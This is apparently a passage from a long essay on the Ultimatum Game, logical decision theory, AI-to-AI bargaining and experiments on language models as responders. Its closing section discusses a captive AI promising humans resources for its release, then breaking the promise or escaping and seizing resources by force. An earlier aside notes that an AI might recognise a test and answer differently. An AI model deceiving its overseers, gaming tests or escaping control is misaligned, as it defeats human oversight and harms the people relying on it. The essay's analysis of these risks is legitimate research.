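Yudkowsky suggests that people who reject low offers behave rather like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. He cites acceptance rates from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). Calvillo and Burgeno showed 306 undergraduates 20 offers from a $10 pot, four at each amount from $1 to $5, and told them that a random subset would be paid according to their decisions.

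The students also took a 17-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. One question asks for the price of a ball that is $1 cheaper than a bat, when the pair sells for $1.10. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In the table, "high scorers" are the 96 students who answered at least five questions correctly. Their rates are approximate because they come from a graph.

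| Offer | All students accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects | Yudkowsky's rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 | 62% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 | 55% |

Offering $4 instead of $5 costs the proposer an average of 6 cents across all the students, which is too little to distinguish from chance in this sample. Lower offers cost her much more, because the students refuse them far more often than Yudkowsky's rule prescribes. Their refusals deter unfair offers but destroy more money than deterrence requires.

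A $4 offer to high scorers earns the proposer $5.52 on average, 57 cents more than an even split. To remove that gain, high scorers would have to accept $4 no more than about 82% of the time. The most reflective students are therefore the ones to whom a proposer can profitably offer less than half, as one would expect if reflection moved people towards CDT. It does not move them very far, since they still refuse about three-quarters of $1 offers.

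Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that refusing is an automatic reaction that reflective people can override, or that high scorers understand the game better. Test scores explained only about 2% of the variation in decisions. The rates also depend heavily on the procedure. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 54% of 184 students accepted a single offer of $2, twice the rate in the table.

### Why people refuse

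Similar refusal rates could come from different motives, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes or reciprocity, the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. To tell these motives apart, experimenters can limit the proposer to two possible offers, keeping one fixed and varying the other. Using this kind of design, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* that people reject identical offers at different rates depending on the alternative. They are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 if the proposer could not have offered more.

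Someone who cared only about the final division would respond to the same $2 offer in the same way each time. Gigerenzer and McElreath (2003), in *Social Intelligence in Games*, describe similar evidence from a 1995 experiment by Blount, in which people who rejected low offers from other people very rarely rejected them from a computer that chose at random. LDT can explain both results, because refusing cannot improve an offer the proposer couldn't change. But reciprocity explains them equally well, because a proposer with no choice has not been unkind.

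Dislike of inequality explains some evidence from Papua New Guinea better than Yudkowsky's rule does. Responders there commonly refused offers of more than half, all of which the rule would accept. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students*, part of an economics textbook, explains that these responders would rather have nothing than take part in a very unequal outcome, even one in their favour, or owe someone for a large gift.

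Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, ask whether moral reasoning could explain refusals. In their model, people care about their own money, may dislike having less than the other player (which the researchers call "spite"), and may act partly as if everyone else will adopt their strategy. The researchers prove that people in this model refuse positive offers only if they have some spite. Imagining that everyone acts alike gives no reason to refuse by itself. If everyone refused offers as low as the ones they make, they would all get nothing. Refusing only lower offers would make no difference, because nobody would make them.

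Moral reasoning strengthens spite because it reduces the weight a person puts on their own money in the actual game. Without moral reasoning, the responder who minds every dollar he is behind as much as losing 50 cents accepts no less than $2.50. If he gives moral reasoning a weight of 0.4, his own money counts for only 0.6 as much. He then accepts an offer y only if 0.6y is at least 0.5(10 − 2y), so his minimum rises to about $3.13.

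This result does not count against LDT, because the model treats a responder's beliefs about offers as fixed and so ignores any effect of his policy on the proposer. The model also leaves out reciprocity, and it underestimates how large an offer people will refuse. With preferences estimated from 96 people in an earlier experiment, it predicts that the lowest offer a responder will accept averages about 3% of the money, compared with about 33% in another study that the researchers cite.

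People may also refuse because they don't quite believe that the game is one-shot. Gigerenzer and McElreath report that a group of Ayizo farmers in Benin declined to play, partly for this reason. A responder who expects others to hear about his decision can have a good CDT reason to refuse. Still, people behave differently in one-shot and repeated games, so they are not simply confusing the two.

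A habit of refusing could have evolved because of its effect on reputation. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) showed that fair behaviour can evolve if proposers can find out what responders have accepted before. Responders who are known to refuse small offers then get larger ones. Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, argues that evolution may fail to eliminate costly punishment of unfair offers, even though accepting could do better and could not do worse. If nearly everyone makes fair offers, the punishers rarely lose any money by refusing. Skyrms is explaining how such behaviour could survive, and he says explicitly that he is not criticising the theory of rational choice.

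A sharper test of LDT against reciprocity would keep the proposer's intentions the same and vary what she knows about the responder. Some proposers would see the responder's policy before making an offer and others would not, and he would know which kind he was facing. A reciprocator would refuse a deliberate $1 offer from either kind, whereas LDT gives a responder much less reason to refuse a proposer who knew nothing about him. The students in Calvillo and Burgeno's study faced roughly this second kind of proposer, since they believed that earlier participants had made the offers without knowing who would receive them. They refused four out of five of the $1 offers, which looks more like reciprocity, or dislike of inequality, than LDT, unless each student was counting on many others to decide the same way.

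## What follows for bargaining between AI systems?

The case for refusing low offers depends on how well the proposer can predict the responder. Human proposers mostly have to guess, but software is easier to predict. A proposer with a copy of an AI responder can test every possible offer on it thousands of times, and will probably offer $1 if the AI accepts $1 in those tests. A proposer with the source code may be able to work out the AI's policy without running it.

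Testing a responder may not show a proposer whether a low offer is worthwhile. Under Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, the responder accepts a $1 offer about 55.2% of the time, and the proposer gains by offering $1 only if that rate is above about 55.6%. A thousand trials would measure the rate only to within about three percentage points, so the proposer couldn't tell whether it was above or below the threshold. A capable AI might also recognise a test and answer differently. Reading the responder's code would settle the question, but a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read in this way.

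### The optimistic view

If AI agents can predict each other, graded rejection might make threats rare. Graded rejection also works in other games, such as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 if they crash. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

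Suppose one driver commits to going straight. The other can swerve with probability 97%, which gives the first an expected payoff of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss would have given. The second driver loses about 4 on average, far less than the 100 he would lose by never swerving. A driver who knows the other will follow this policy gains nothing by committing first. On this view, capable agents would have little reason to threaten each other or rush into commitments.

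### When neither side adapts

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) gives the name "Fair Policy" to this plan of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it.

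The other side may not respond to the Fair Policy as hoped. An agent with this policy refuses to adapt to the other side's demand, because adapting would invite exploitation. The other side has the same reason not to adapt, so it may fix a high demand and expect the fair agent to give way. The result is a commitment race, in which each party hurries to fix its demand before the other's can influence it.

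Updateless agents can have this problem too. If each ignores what it knows about the other's demand, they are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to go straight if it thinks the other will probably swerve, and they may disagree about how likely that is.

Two agents that both use logical decision theory may still choose different demands. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. They may also have to commit before they are especially capable. Nearly universal adoption of fair demands would make sense if all capable agents reasoned so similarly that one agent's choice of a fair demand implied the same choice by the rest, but sharing a decision theory does not guarantee that much similarity.

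A commenter objected that agents could have other reasons for moderation. They might simulate the other side and see that it would refuse a high demand, or know that most agents accept only roughly fair offers. DiGiovanni replied that an agent with a high demand can reason from simulation too, and expect the fair agent to notice its commitment and give way. He added that insisting on fairness with everyone is risky if some agents are stubborn. He still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them. He objects to the confidence that capable agents will always avoid disaster.

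In the Ultimatum Game, whether a proposer commits to a low offer depends heavily on her beliefs about responders. If she commits to offering $1 and the responder follows the graded rule, they lose the $10 about 45% of the time. The rule penalises her so lightly that she would still expect to gain from the commitment if even one responder in a hundred would accept anything. If all the other responders refused everything below $5, she would expect to gain only if more than five in nine would accept anything. But she and a responder who refused low offers would then lose the $10 every time. A responder therefore has to weigh deterring low offers against losing the money, and the best balance depends on how many proposers will make low offers anyway.

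### The proposer as a stone

A proposer could make itself completely unresponsive, so that it offers $1 no matter how the responder would react. A logical decision theory (LDT) agent gets out of the way of a rolling boulder, because the boulder isn't rolling in order to make people move. If LDT agents give way to anything that can't reason about them, a proposer has an incentive to lose that ability, or to appear to lack it. A company can do something similar by sending a representative who has no authority to change the terms.

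One reply extends Yudkowsky's distinction between a robot built to demand $9 and a poor harvest. The responder should apply the graded rule to the stone's offer if someone made the stone unresponsive to get a better deal, but take what he can get if nobody was trying to influence him.

Suppose a company's AI negotiator always offers $1. It is hard for a responder to tell whether the company chose that figure after studying how responders behave or for unrelated reasons. If the reasons are unrelated, a responder who applies the graded rule loses about 45 cents on average and deters nobody. But if he accepts whenever the reasons seem unrelated, companies will learn to disguise their reasons. A formal version of LDT might show how to handle this uncertainty, but nobody has derived the acceptance rule from one, even for the basic game.

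### Programs that read each other

AI agents don't need LDT to cooperate based on each other's code. DiGiovanni cites McAfee's classic example of a Prisoner's Dilemma program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose two CDT agents each choose a program to play on their behalf, and the programs can read each other's code. If one agent submits McAfee's program, CDT recommends that the other submit it too, because doing so causes the first agent's program to cooperate, while submitting any other program would cause it to defect.

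McAfee's program is fragile, because one extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. More flexible programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too. All of these programs are conditional commitments, meaning binding commitments whose content depends on what the other party has committed to.

Conditional commitments work well when both sides want the same outcome and need only a guarantee against betrayal. Bargaining is harder because the two sides want different outcomes. One AI might commit to an even split with any partner that agrees to it, while another commits to taking 70% from any partner that agrees to that. These two AIs would reach no deal with each other, even though both commitments are conditional.

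The choice between CDT and LDT may therefore matter less than transparency and timing. A CDT responder that can visibly commit in advance to rejecting low offers gets the same offers as an LDT responder. In practice, the theories differ mainly when the responder could not commit beforehand but the proposer still predicted its response accurately.

It is also unclear whether training will produce LDT agents. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how much reward to expect from each action. Under some assumptions, such a system can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends.

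### Making conflict less costly

If AIs may make incompatible demands whatever their decision theory, it would help to make the resulting conflicts less destructive. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a plan for work on this, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

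Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other made an incompatible one. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both have a reason to keep their demands unconditional.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. One example is simulated conflict. The AIs make the same demands as before, but if bargaining fails, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a real war would destroy half of it, and each side is equally likely to win. Each expects 25 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. They can agree to replace the war without agreeing on what is fair.

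Another example is a surrogate goal. An AI gives its successor an extra goal that doesn't matter to the original AI, such as keeping a worthless coin intact. The successor gives in to threats against the coin as readily as it would to equally credible threats against its real goals, even when the threats against the coin are slightly easier to carry out. A threatener then has a reason to threaten the coin, and if it carries out the threat, it damages only the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe a more general method, in which the parties play a "token game" and use an agreed rule to translate its result into an outcome of the real game.

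The main difficulty is that making conflict less destructive can encourage higher demands. In the war example, suppose an AI can demand 50 and be sure of getting it, or demand 60 and risk a conflict. If the conflict would be a real war, demanding 60 is better on average only if the other side gives in more than about 71% of the time. If the war would be simulated, the AI still gets 50 on average when its demand fails, so demanding 60 is better whenever there is any chance that the other side gives in.

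Each AI will therefore want assurance that the arrangement hasn't raised the other's demands. DiGiovanni considers two conditions. Under participation independence, an AI demands what it would have demanded if the other hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have chosen if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. For example, an AI that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

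Even with such an assurance, an AI might worry that others will stay out of the arrangement and bargain harder against those who join. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which agents would avoid these problems and all choose to take part. But their proof assumes that agents commit independently, that they don't expect those who stay out to punish those who join, and that each can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances. It is unclear how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

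An early mistake could also rule out these arrangements. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but says a lack of staff is holding the work back.

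### How language models respond to offers

Researchers have begun to test language models as responders in the Ultimatum Game, mostly with open models much weaker than the best current systems. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B play for pots of 2 to 10, running each set-up 100 times. They found that the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time was close to 1, and concluded that it accepts any positive offer.

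They also estimate that the model treats each unit it is behind as equivalent to losing 0.454 units of its own. For a pot of 10, this estimate conflicts with the switching point. A responder with that weighting would value an offer of 1 at 1 − 0.454 × 8, or about −2.6, and would refuse it. The switching point is more direct evidence of how the model behaves.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, offered shares of 100 tokens to Llama-3.3-70B. It began accepting at about 30 tokens, or at about 10 when the prompt told it to be altruistic. They also added six worked examples to the prompt and varied how many showed someone accepting, which moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40 tokens.

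*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that steering Qwen3-4B towards sadness or disgust made it reject unfair offers more often. A proposer who tests a model therefore also needs to know its prompt, and one who can influence the prompt may be able to lower the smallest offer the model will accept.

An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether a model is responding to the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gave 12 small open models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Refusing paid the responder nothing in one version and 40 points in the other, where the responder should have refused any offer below 40.

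Only R1-Distill set its threshold correctly in the second version, refusing offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepting offers of 40 or more. It was also the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, but one model isn't enough to show that the training was responsible. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the standard version, the opposite of what Corazzini and colleagues found for Gemma-7B.

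Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the standard version. When refusing paid 40, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf suggests that the model had memorised the threshold of about a third that studies of people often report.

Even R1-Distill's correct answers are weak evidence about its decision theory, since CDT, EDT and LDT all recommend choosing 40 points over 37 when nobody is predicting the responder. Refusing $1 in the standard game is also weak evidence, because a CDT agent that dislikes unfairness may do the same. The test suggested earlier for human responders would be more informative. In some games only, the model would be told that the proposer had seen its policy. If the model refused more often in those games, that would be some evidence of LDT-like reasoning, provided that it understood the game.

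Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues produced a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses such questions to measure how similarly two models reason. Some are about attitudes, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Others test understanding, such as whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where seeing the contents could change what she does. Good answers would show that a model understands these theories, but it might still bargain differently.

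Results for one model may not apply to its successor. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mainly in repeated games. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An AI system that relied on tests of an earlier version of its bargaining partner could therefore badly misjudge the newer version.

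### Why a stronger AI need not be fair to humans

As a proposer, an LDT agent offers $1 to any responder who would accept that, so it is not generous by nature. Similarly, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor's decision depends on the agent's. If someone filled the boxes without predicting anything, the agent would take both.

Some people hope that a far more powerful AI would leave humanity a share of the universe's resources for game-theoretic reasons. Suppose people are holding such an AI captive, and it promises them half of those resources in return for its release. The AI has a reason to keep the promise only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. If they can't tell whether it will keep the promise, they will release a deceptive AI as readily as an honest one, and the AI doubles its share by breaking the promise.

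If an AI promises people half the universe in return for its release, they might reason that a 50% chance of honesty is worth a quarter of the universe on average. But if they would release the AI based on that guess, it has no reason to be honest. For the bargain to work, they would have to understand its mind well enough to verify what it would do long after its release. People who could do that could probably build an AI that wanted to help them in the first place.

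In the Ultimatum Game, the proposer also keeps nothing unless the responder agrees, so the responder can make her lose money by refusing. Humans bargaining with an AI might not have this power. An AI that could escape or take the resources by force would lose nothing if they refused its offer.
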